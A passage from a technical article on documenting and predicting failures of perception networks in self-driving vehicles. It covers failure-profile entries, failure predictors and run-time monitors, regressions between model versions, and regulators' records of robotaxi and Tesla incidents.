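| Model | A log of design decisions and the reasons for them | The team had good reasons to choose this model |
| Verification | Test results from independent testers | The model meets the requirements for the network |

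A failure profile can show that one of these claims is false. If haze above 0.5 lies within the car's operating conditions, the last claim is false. The team can train on additional foggy images, rely on another sensor, or, as Hawkins suggests, let the car drive only up to a certain level of fog. Restricting the car changes its operating conditions, so the team has to revise the documents from the first stage onwards.

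Hawkins doesn't fill in the list of known insufficiencies. The haze result is the obvious first entry, but to write it the team would need to relate the haze scale to something a car can measure on the road, such as visibility in metres.

### Fourteen safety concerns

Evaluators who have to name a root cause can start from a published list of safety concerns, which Abrecht and colleagues define as sources of functional insufficiencies in a neural network. The list sorts fourteen concerns into four groups. The examples in the table are for the shuttle.

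| Group | Safety concerns | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-world context | Nobody can specify the operating conditions in full; the data don't cover them; the world changes over time | E-scooters become common after training |
| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage between datasets; poor labels; biased data; data from a different source than in use | The developers filmed with another camera |
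| Network characteristics | Side effects of training choices; unreliable confidence scores; brittleness; incomprehensibility | The segmenter finds a person in one frame and loses them in the next |
| Analysis and evaluation | Mismatch between intention, specification and implementation; scores that ignore safety; unknown predictions in rare cases | A distant pedestrian counts as much in the score as a near one |

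The same error can come from different concerns, which need different repairs. If a network misses a stop sign because of a sticker made to fool it, the concern is brittleness, and training on such stickers may help. If the network has never been trained on that design of sign, the developers need images of it. Abrecht and colleagues leave repairs out of their list because the right repair depends on the system, whereas the concerns apply across projects.

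The list grew from nine concerns in a 2020 paper. Most of the growth came from dividing one broad concern about data into four. The team also added two concerns, the side effects of training choices and the mismatch between intention and implementation. These changes came from discussions among safety experts, and nobody has tested whether different evaluators would assign the same failure to the same concern. A lack of winter images, for example, could count as poor coverage, biased data or a different data source, so the list works better as a set of questions than as labels for counting failures.

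Abrecht and colleagues also warn that two networks can reach the same score and still have completely different insufficiencies. Each entry in a failure profile therefore has to identify the trained version of the model, not just its design.

### What a model card leaves out

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents in which developers tell users what a model is for, how they evaluated it and what its limits are. Carion and colleagues follow that structure in the card for SAM 3 and add a separate section on limitations.

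The researchers recommend further training for "niche domains" and tell users to evaluate safety for their own use. Neither piece of advice gives a failure rate for any condition. The card names the metrics and the test datasets, but the results are elsewhere in the paper.

| What a safety engineer needs | What SAM 3's card and limitations section give |
| --- | --- |
| A condition that people can recognise or measure | Broad areas, such as medical terms and thermal imagery |
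| An error type | "Struggles to generalize", which could mean a missed object or a bad mask |
| A rate and the number of trials | None |
| The version | Version 1.0, 2025 |
| The consequence | None, apart from advice not to use the model for subjective judgments about people or objects |
| A mitigation | Further training on images from the user's own area |

Some of these gaps are unavoidable. People use SAM 3 for many kinds of work, so Meta can't know whether a missed hand will stop a robot, spoil a video edit or have no effect. ISO/PAS 8800 similarly leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle.

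Other gaps are avoidable. By default, SAM 3 shows its video output 15 frames late, which is half a second at 30 frames per second, and uses the delay to discard new objects that it detected in fewer than half of those frames. This reduces false detections, but a laboratory using SAM 3 to look for hands near a robot could miss a hand that the model detected only briefly. The delay and the discard rule appear in the technical appendix but not in the card or the limitations section, so an engineer who reads only the card would not know to test for them.

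### One entry, filled in

The following entry is invented. It continues the example of the shuttle's segmenter in low sun and adds a test with a dummy on a closed road.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Condition | Sun less than 10° above the horizon and within 30° of the driving direction; dry road; pedestrian 10 to 50 m ahead |
| Measured property | Separability of the person from a band around them, measured with equal numbers of pixels inside and outside. It is lower for missed people. Darkening the glare behind each person reduced the misses from 120 to 50, and darkening an equal area elsewhere reduced them to 117 |
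| Error type | Missed detection: no "pedestrian" mask with an IoU above 0.5 |
| Rate with interval | 120 of 400 people, or 30% (95% interval: 24% to 36%). At noon: 20 of 400, or 5% |
| Data and model version | Ten images from each of 40 drives, December 2025 and January 2026, one person per image; segmenter 3.2, confidence threshold 0.5, standard front camera |
| Consequence | In 6 of 80 approaches at 40 km/h (7.5%, interval 3% to 16%), the segmenter first found the dummy less than 23 m ahead, too late for the bus to stop |
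| Mitigation | The bus slows to 20 km/h when the sun is in this position. In 80 more approaches at that speed, the segmenter always found the dummy in time |
| Open doubts | Nobody knows why the segmenter still misses 50 people without the glare. The images show no wheelchair users and no wet roads. The dummy wore only a dark coat. The 10° limit comes from tests at 4° and 16° |

The interval in the fourth row allows for the fact that images from one drive resemble each other. If every drive contributes m images and the results within a drive have a correlation of ρ, the images carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

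effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With m = 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the 400 images count as about 210 independent images. Treating all 400 as independent would have given an interval of 26% to 35%, which is too narrow.

The miss rate is 30% per image but 7.5% per approach, because the segmenter usually finds the person in another frame in time. An entry needs both rates, since the per-image rate alone would exaggerate the danger and the per-approach rate alone would leave developers few errors to study.

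The bus can act on the condition because it is measurable. A computer can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and location, so the bus can slow down without detecting glare, though it will also slow down unnecessarily under thick cloud. Nobody could program the safeguard from an entry that said only "difficult light". The evidence for the mitigation is limited, since 80 approaches without a late detection are still consistent with a true late-detection rate of almost 4%.

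If the entry left out the confidence threshold, a colleague who repeated the test at 0.3 and found fewer misses might wrongly credit the latest update.

### Objections to failure lists

Failure lists can keep growing, because conditions combine without limit and every new test adds some, but much of this growth is duplication. In the earlier test on celebrity portraits, all seven of the worst slices involved hats and described one failure mode. Evaluators can merge entries that share a measured cause and rank the rest by their consequences instead of by the number of errors. Before merging, someone has to show by experiment that the cause is the same, and a team without the time for that will end up with a long list or with careless merging.

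Another complaint is that the wording is too vague to test, and published examples support this. Hawkins's requirement on false stop signs can be read in at least two ways. It may mean that the detector must be right in more than 99% of frames without a sign. Read literally, it forbids only a false-detection rate above 99%, so a detector that reports a false sign in 98 of 100 frames would pass. At ten frames per second, even the stricter reading allows a false sign every ten seconds on average.

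A requirement can be unclear even when it gives numbers. Abbaspour and colleagues require the software that recognises motorways to classify at least 99% of cases correctly and to make at most one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the software would make 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit would allow 1,800 errors and the second only one.

Evaluators can check an entry's wording by asking a second team to collect matching images from the entry alone. If one team films at dusk and the other films into the sun, the description of the condition is too vague.

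The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can show a list is complete. Abrecht and colleagues accept this, writing that the world is too complex for anyone to anticipate all rare cases and that testing can't uncover every undesirable property of a network. ISO 21448 doesn't require a complete list. It separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and requires engineers to show that the remaining risk from the unknown ones is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in use.

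Evaluators can estimate how much a list of failure modes leaves out. Suppose they take 300 misses from random driving, sort them by failure mode, and find 12 modes that occur only once. Under the Good–Turing method, published in 1953, the estimated chance that the next miss belongs to a mode not yet seen is about 12 / 300, or 4%. If the detector misses 0.3% of pedestrians overall, it would miss about 0.012% of pedestrians, or 1 in 8,300, for reasons that aren't on the list.

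The estimate works only if the misses are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving, so misses found by deliberately searching for weak slices can't be used. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the unlisted failures are. A mode that accounts for one miss in 10,000 would probably not appear among the 300, but it could be the one in which the bus doesn't brake for a child.

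## Does a failure profile predict failures in new images and new model versions?

The evaluators who wrote the shuttle's low-sun entry measured a miss rate of 30% on 40 winter drives. The entry is only useful if it also holds on new drives. To test this, they film 400 people in low sun on 40 drives through other streets, and write down in advance that the segmenter should miss about 120. Both measurements are uncertain, so anything from about 85 to 155 misses is consistent with the entry. If the segmenter misses only 40, the stated condition, low sun, is probably incomplete, perhaps because most of the first drives passed the same row of white house fronts.

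Known failures can also point to untested conditions. Chen and colleagues took the weak slices that HiBug2 had found and replaced one attribute value in each with the most similar alternative, which might turn "black coat" into "navy coat". The detector YOLOv8 performed 64.6% below its overall level on the new slices, and 18.0% below it on slices that a GPT model proposed without information about the detector's failures. For an image classifier, however, the drop was larger on GPT's slices (18.4%) than on those derived from known failures (7.6%).

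The low-sun entry predicts how many people the segmenter will miss, but not which ones. Predicting individual errors requires a score for each output.

### Three kinds of failure predictor

A failure predictor scores each output, and a higher score should mean the output is more likely to be wrong. A run-time monitor is a program that computes this score while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

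The simplest predictor uses the model's own confidence. A segmenter gives each pixel a probability for every class, and the predictor treats a pixel whose highest probability is 0.40 as more likely to be wrong than one at 0.97. This predictor misses errors that the model makes with high confidence, as when the segmenter labeled a tiger as a person.

Another kind of predictor measures how far an output lies from those the model produced in training. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, use the Mahalanobis distance:

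distance = √((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

Here o is the list of 19 class scores for one pixel, μ is the average list for correctly labeled training pixels of the predicted class, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much the scores vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are only two scores, which vary independently with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.02. If a pixel differs from the average by 0.06 in both, the differences are 0.6 and 3 standard deviations, so its distance is √(0.6² + 3²) ≈ 3.1. Nearly all of this distance comes from the second score because it usually varies much less than the first.

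Engineers often use such distances as alarms for unfamiliar inputs, but a model may handle those inputs correctly and may fail on familiar ones.

The third approach is to train a second model on past errors. *FSNet* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) compares a segmenter's output with the ground truth, marks every wrong pixel, and trains another network to predict which pixels are wrong. That network's inputs are the image, the segmenter's output and some of the segmenter's internal features.

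### How AUROC ranks the predictors

Researchers usually rank failure predictors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold on the predictor's score. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

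Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong output with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong output scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC depends on the test images as well as the predictor, so two AUROC values are comparable only if they come from the same images. For example, the low-sun entry can be used as a predictor that raises an alarm whenever the sun is low. In the evaluators' 400 low-sun and 400 noon images, this rule catches 120 of 140 misses and raises a false alarm for 280 of the 660 people the segmenter found, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. If the sun is low in only 5% of images, the same rule has an AUROC of 0.60, because most misses then happen at other times.

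Rahman and colleagues trained their predictors and segmenters on Cityscapes and tested them on three datasets. The table gives the AUROC for one segmenter, DeepLabV2.

| Predictor | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Separate network trained on errors | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| FSNet, with the segmenter's internal features | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

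The segmenter's mean IoU fell from 33% on Cityscapes to about 23% on the other two datasets. All the predictors also got worse on these unfamiliar streets, although FSNet got worse by the least.

Even a good predictor can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Munich, 2022), presents a method for predicting when a self-driving system will have to hand control to a person. The method catches over 86% of these events seven seconds in advance, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. If one driving sequence in 1,000 ends in such an event, those rates would mean about 170 false alarms for each correct one.

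### Why a higher AUROC can leave more errors

Rejecting more doubtful outputs should mean fewer errors, but it leaves the system with less information about the scene. Coverage is the share of outputs the system keeps, and the retained failure rate is the share of those that are wrong.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, tested this on the connected regions that three segmenters outlined in street images. They counted a region as failed if it didn't overlap any real object of its class. Both of their predictors used the segmenter's probabilities and the region's size, among other features. One was a simple statistical model, and the other was an adaptation of an earlier method called MetaSeg. On 200 Cityscapes images segmented by DeepLabV3, the results were:

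| Predictor | AUROC | Failure rate at 90% coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple model | 0.8375 | 24.464% |
| MetaSeg | 0.8420 | 24.709% |

MetaSeg had the higher AUROC but kept slightly more failures. The gap was 0.245 percentage points (95% interval 0.004 to 0.475).

This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the failure rate depends on which outputs fall above one cutoff. Suppose there are 20 outputs, four of them wrong, and the system rejects the two with the highest scores. Predictor A ranks two wrong outputs first and the other two last. Predictor B ranks two right outputs first, then all four wrong ones, then the other 14 right ones.

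| | AUROC | Wrong outputs among the 18 kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor A | 0.50 | 2 |
| Predictor B | 0.875 | 4 |

The two measures also weight images differently. Kang and colleagues computed AUROC over all regions together, but rejected about 10% of the regions in each image and then averaged the results over images. A predictor that recognises difficult images can raise its AUROC by giving all their regions high scores, but this doesn't help it choose which regions to reject within an image. The researchers don't establish which of these effects caused their result.

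MetaSeg's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. It kept fewer failures than a ranking by entropy in all 12 combinations of segmenter and image set, but never showed an advantage over the simple model's failure probability. Entropy, computed from that probability, measures only uncertainty about whether a region is wrong, so it is the same for a region with a 5% chance of being wrong as for one with a 95% chance. Ranking by entropy therefore keeps regions that are almost certainly wrong, which makes it easy to beat.

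Many errors also remained after the simple model rejected a tenth of the regions. In fog, rain, snow and darkness, 48% to 57% of the regions it kept were failures, depending on the segmenter. Some of these regions are tiny, so the share of the image that was wrong may be much smaller. But the figures leave out people the segmenter missed entirely, because a missed person has no region to score.

### Predicting missed people

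Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, get around this by scoring the whole image. They label an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone in it, and train a monitor to predict the label. The monitor works as follows:

1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the monitor reads its internal features.
2. DINO, a general-purpose image model trained without human labels, produces its own description of the same image.
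3. Small trained networks convert both into lists of 64 numbers.
4. The monitor computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.
5. The monitor rejects the image if the cosine is below a threshold, which the researchers set for a 5% false-alarm rate on COCO.

YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in COCO photographs, and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor's AUROC was 0.93, while three alarms for unfamiliar inputs scored between 0.52 and 0.54. Those alarms did barely better than chance because the photographs came from the same source as the training images, and YOLOv8's misses there had little to do with unfamiliarity.

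Zimmermann and colleagues don't say how many images the monitor rejected, but their figures imply that those images contained at least 239 of every 1,000 people. YOLOv8 finds 643 of every 1,000. Even if all 643 were in accepted images, the 84.5% recall there means those images contained at most 761 people. The number in rejected images is probably higher than 239, because YOLOv8 also found people in those images. YOLOv8 has more chances to miss someone in a crowded photograph, so the monitor may have learned partly to reject crowds. A shuttle that slowed down for every crowd would be safer, but evaluators should check whether the monitor does better than a rule that counts people.

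The gain was smaller on unfamiliar images. On the bad-weather photographs in COCO-O, recall among accepted images rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, and across all six COCO-O groups it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% recall on new kinds of images too, but its own results contradict this.

### Rejecting doubtful pixels on new streets

Henriksson and colleagues tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could make a segmenter acceptable in places where it wasn't trained. They ran three Cityscapes-trained networks on four driving datasets and rejected the pixels with the largest distances. Their example safety requirement was a risk (1 − IoU) of at most 15% while keeping at least half of the pixels. The table shows results for the network that did best outside Cityscapes, a version of DeepLabv3+.

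| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC | Pixels kept at 15% risk | Meets requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscapes, new cities | 81.0% | 0.88 | 98.7% | Yes |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 74.7% | 0.79 | 93.5% | Yes |
| A2D2, south-eastern Germany | 68.8% | 0.69 | 42.7% | No |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5% | 0.73 | 0.6% | No |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.07% | No |

The system had to reject only about 1% of pixels in the Cityscapes images but more than 99% in the American ones. The datasets also differ in camera position and labeling rules, so the change of streets doesn't explain the whole drop in performance.

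Even so, the results are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds separately for each image, which they acknowledge isn't possible while driving. A stricter threshold increased the risk on several test sets for PSPNet, one of the other networks, because the system was rejecting correct pixels. The researchers also point out that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the danger, so the vehicle still has to slow down or respond in some other way.

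### Which failures carry over to another model

Chen and colleagues ranked slices of street images by how badly each of four detectors did on them. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average between detectors. The overlap was 73% between four sizes of a model that estimates people's poses, and only 31% between three image classifiers. They suggest that detectors share failures because some objects are hard for any detector, whereas the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. Many slices share an attribute, so a few conditions, such as heavy occlusion, might account for much of the 86%.

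These were different models, not successive versions of one. The closest evidence on versions comes from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, in which Nagao and Machida (2026) ran several detectors, including three generations of YOLO, on the same 2,000 simulated driving images. The overlap, calculated from their figures, is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Overlap |
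| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5n and YOLOv8n | 15.6% | 25.0% | 62% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 63% |
| YOLOv8n and SSD | 15.3% | 27.5% | 56% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 35% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 27.1% | 29% |

If the errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about 10%. Most errors carried over between neighbouring YOLO generations, but more than a third did not. Switching to a different design usually changed more of the errors, though SSD shared almost as many with YOLOv8n as the other YOLO versions did. The images come from one simulated town, so the percentages may differ on real streets.

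An old failure profile is a good list of conditions to test first in a new version. For SAM 2, that list would have included branching shapes, which SAM had trouble with and SAM 2 still does. The old failure rates don't carry over, and the new version may also fail in ways the old one didn't.

### Negative flips

A better average can hide new failures. Suppose the old version of the shuttle's segmenter misses 120 of 400 people in low sun and the new version misses 80. It may have found 40 more people and lost none, or found 70 more and lost 30 whom the old version had detected. Researchers call the second kind of change a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

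negative flip rate = (images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / all images

which is 30 / 400, or 7.5%, in the second case. Developers who only compare the two miss rates see the same improvement in both cases.

Retesting only the images on which the old version had low confidence would miss some flips. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips are most likely when developers add classes, and can affect even confident, correct predictions. Adding an e-scooter class to the shuttle's segmenter could therefore make it miss pedestrians it used to find easily. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that, for language models too, the old model's low confidence didn't fully explain which answers became wrong.

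Some flips are noise. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) shows detectors that find a person in one image and miss them in another that looks almost the same. To measure this noise, evaluators can run the old version on neighbouring video frames and count how often its answer changes. If it changes for 6% of people, a negative flip rate of 7.5% is weak evidence of a new failure. But if 20 of the 30 newly missed people are in wheelchairs, the evaluators have probably found a new failure mode.

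### What to retest after an update

How much evaluators need to retest depends on what the developers changed.

| Change | What to retest |
| --- | --- |
| Same network on new hardware or in a new file format | Run the same images through both systems and investigate any difference in output |
| New confidence threshold or tracker | The per-approach miss rate for every entry in the profile |
| Retraining on more data | Every entry on fresh images, a random sample of driving, and negative flips |
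| An added class | As for retraining, with extra images of the old classes that resemble the new one |
| A different network design | All of the above, plus a new search for weak slices |

The first row is needed because moving a network to a new system can change its behaviour even without retraining. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) describes such faults in how the new system prepares images, converts stored parameters or handles the output.

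Changes outside the network can also affect what the system reports. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (2026) describes software that picks out unusual events in video from flights. Its tracker had counted small jitters in the boxes around parked vehicles as movement, and the software had used those false movements to learn what normal traffic looks like. After the developers corrected how the tracker measures speed, the software had only 33 observations from one flight instead of 228, too few to learn from, and it stopped reporting a car it had reported before.

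For staged tests, evaluators should keep the result for every setting, not just a total. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests models that predict how a scene will change, explains that a model can pass in three of four settings both before and after an update, even though it got worse in one setting and better in another. If the shuttle's new segmenter now passes in dim light, where the old one failed, but fails in low sun, where the old one passed, the total is the same but the shuttle has a new problem on winter afternoons.

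Run-time monitors need retesting too, because most of them depend on the network they monitor. The average scores used in the Mahalanobis distance come from one network's outputs, and Zimmermann and colleagues trained their monitor on YOLOv8's internal features and misses. After an update, developers have to recompute or retrain these monitors and set new thresholds, and evaluators have to measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate again. The rule that slows the shuttle in low sun depends only on the sun's position, so an update won't change when it applies, but the new version may no longer need the rule, or may need it at 15° instead of 10°.

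## What do failures on public roads show about failure profiles?

The shuttle bus in low sun is an invented example, but robotaxis and driver-assistance systems have failed on US roads in smoke, floodwater, glare and roadworks. Regulators' files on these cases rarely give a failure rate, but they often show whether the developers knew about the condition, and whether the vehicle missed something or detected it and then did the wrong thing.

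### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) case page, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s. The timeline below follows IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) and DeepLearning.AI's *Blind Spot*. The distances assume a constant speed.

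| Time before impact | Distance | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | 112 m | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.6 to 1.5 s | 112 to 30 m | Lidar detected her repeatedly, and the label switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 s | 30 m | She was partly in the car's lane, and the system planned to steer around her as if she were stationary |
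| 1.2 s | 24 m | The system classified her as a bicycle moving into its path and dropped the plan |

The system could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, so it could not label Herzberg correctly. Each time it changed her label, it also discarded her earlier positions, and it needed at least two positions to estimate her speed. Without them, it assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle was travelling along the next lane. Under either assumption, she would not cross in front of the car.

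At 20 m/s, a car braking at 7.5 m/s² needs about 27 m to stop. The car was four times that far from Herzberg when its radar first detected her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was 24 m away, so immediate full braking would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 23 km/h. But Rappler reported that the system suppressed hard braking and steering when it judged a collision imminent.

The sensors therefore detected her in time, but the perception software got her class and motion wrong, and a design decision then delayed the response. The NTSB traced part of the failure to the specification, which "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", although people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. A test that checked only whether the system detected something at her position would have found few misses.

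### Smoke over a fire scene

In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in all 105 affected vehicles. Zoox described the incident behind the recall in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA. On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle came to heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where nobody had put out cones. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. The vehicle drove into the smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under remote guidance, and first responders blocked two of the three lanes with cones.

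Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". This suggests a perception error, but the wording also covers a wrong response, and the field for the cause is blank. The car braked hard, so it eventually detected something, but it is unclear whether that was the smoke, the fire or a vehicle. Heavy smoke was foreseeable, and Zoox had apparently planned for smoke, since it describes the update as enhancing an "existing capability" to detect it.

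Zoox's review found no other event of this kind. The recalled software had been on the road for 58 days by then, but the company doesn't say how often its cars encountered heavy smoke. The failure rate would be 20% if they encountered it five times and 0.2% if they encountered it 500 times.

The company released the update on 15 July and gives no test results for it. To find out whether it works, evaluators would have to stage smoke on a test track and repeat the run many times.

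### Floodwater and closed lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Its perception was correct at least in outline, though Waymo doesn't report how deep the car judged the water to be, but its decision to proceed was wrong. Better water detection alone wouldn't help if the planner was allowed to slow down where it should have stopped.

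Flooding was foreseeable too, and Waymo had built software to detect it. On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, in effect narrowing the ODD of 3,791 vehicles. Such a restriction is quick to apply, but it works only if the weather data and maps identify the risky roads before a car gets there. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

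Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over failures in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, where cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

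Roadworks are among the most foreseeable conditions on a freeway. Waymo describes the Phoenix events as perception errors, although the cars' maps could also have included planned closures. For the Bay Area, Waymo writes that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, so the cause could be perception, decision or both.

In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Albeu, an Albanian news site, reports in *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after cars entered closed sections. The article cites no document, and even if it is right, the cars may have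 entered those sections before the June update.

### A repair that regulators are checking

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after one of its cars in Georgia drove past a bus that was letting students off. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus could drive on too early. The cars had reacted to the bus, which suggests a wrong decision, though a car that lost track of the flashing lights after stopping would behave the same way.

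Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed they now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after the updates.

A later incident shows how a repaired car can still pass a school bus. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

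The car had identified the right possibility but needed a remote assistant to confirm it, even though the lights were flashing in good weather, and the assistant answered wrongly. A failure profile of the detector alone would not include this error, so evaluators would also need to measure how often remote assistants answer such questions wrongly and record what images they receive.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. This doesn't excuse the car, but it shows that evaluators could check Waymo's comparison with people. They would have to count how many Waymo vehicles and how many human-driven vehicles stopped for buses, and how many of each didn't.

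On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy date, so the update did not end the violations. The agency gives no counts and has not yet established the causes. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March.

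Neither statement shows whether the update reduced the risk. If districts had recorded 10 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the update and 15 in the 30 after it, most incidents would have come after the update even though the weekly rate fell from 0.77 to 0.50. Citations could also stop because the cars drove less near schools, as the Austin district had asked, or because nobody was filming. NHTSA could settle much of this by asking Waymo how many stopped buses its cars met each month and how many they passed.

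### Tesla in glare and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone and has a run-time monitor meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the closing summary of the earlier stage, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash.

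NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes therefore suggest two perception errors, one about the road and one about the condition of the cameras. Glare or dust could cause both at once, so a camera-based monitor is least dependable when the driver most needs it. Such conditions were foreseeable, and NHTSA's July request to Tesla calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common".

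Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates degradation from glare. At the time of the summary, NHTSA didn't know which cars had it.

The July request covers much of what a failure profile would contain. Tesla must give the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and name the conditions that the monitor can't recognise. It must also define the "regressions" it tracks internally and supply any comparisons between software versions. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that an estimated 3,203,754 cars were under investigation.

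### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

In a letter to developers of driverless cars dated 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, described cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He called the inability to detect and respond to these situations a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, and said emergency scenes are not "rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

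The letter gives no counts to support that denial, but a simple calculation supports it. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA. If a car meets an emergency scene once in a million miles, the fleet would meet about 100 a year, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one in roughly 80 years. Developers who judge rarity by a single driver's experience will underestimate how often their software meets these scenes.

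Morrison's phrase covers both detection and response, so readers can't tell from it which failed in any of the cases. He asked developers to meet the agency by the end of the month and explain their solutions. Zoox had decided on its recall the day before the letter, after talks with NHTSA, so the letter can't have prompted that decision.

### Known conditions, partial repairs

Only the Tempe system's design did not account for the condition in which it failed. Zoox's software already had some ability to detect smoke, Waymo's cars detected floodwater and stopped for school buses, and Tesla had built a monitor for poor visibility. A list of difficult conditions would therefore not have been enough to prevent most of these failures.

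In the flooded road case, the detector could have passed a test of whether it recognized floodwater. To find the failure, evaluators would have had to give the planner a correct report of deep water with the car moving at several speeds, and check whether the car stopped. The consequences field in a failure profile should be based on this kind of test, even for conditions in which perception works.

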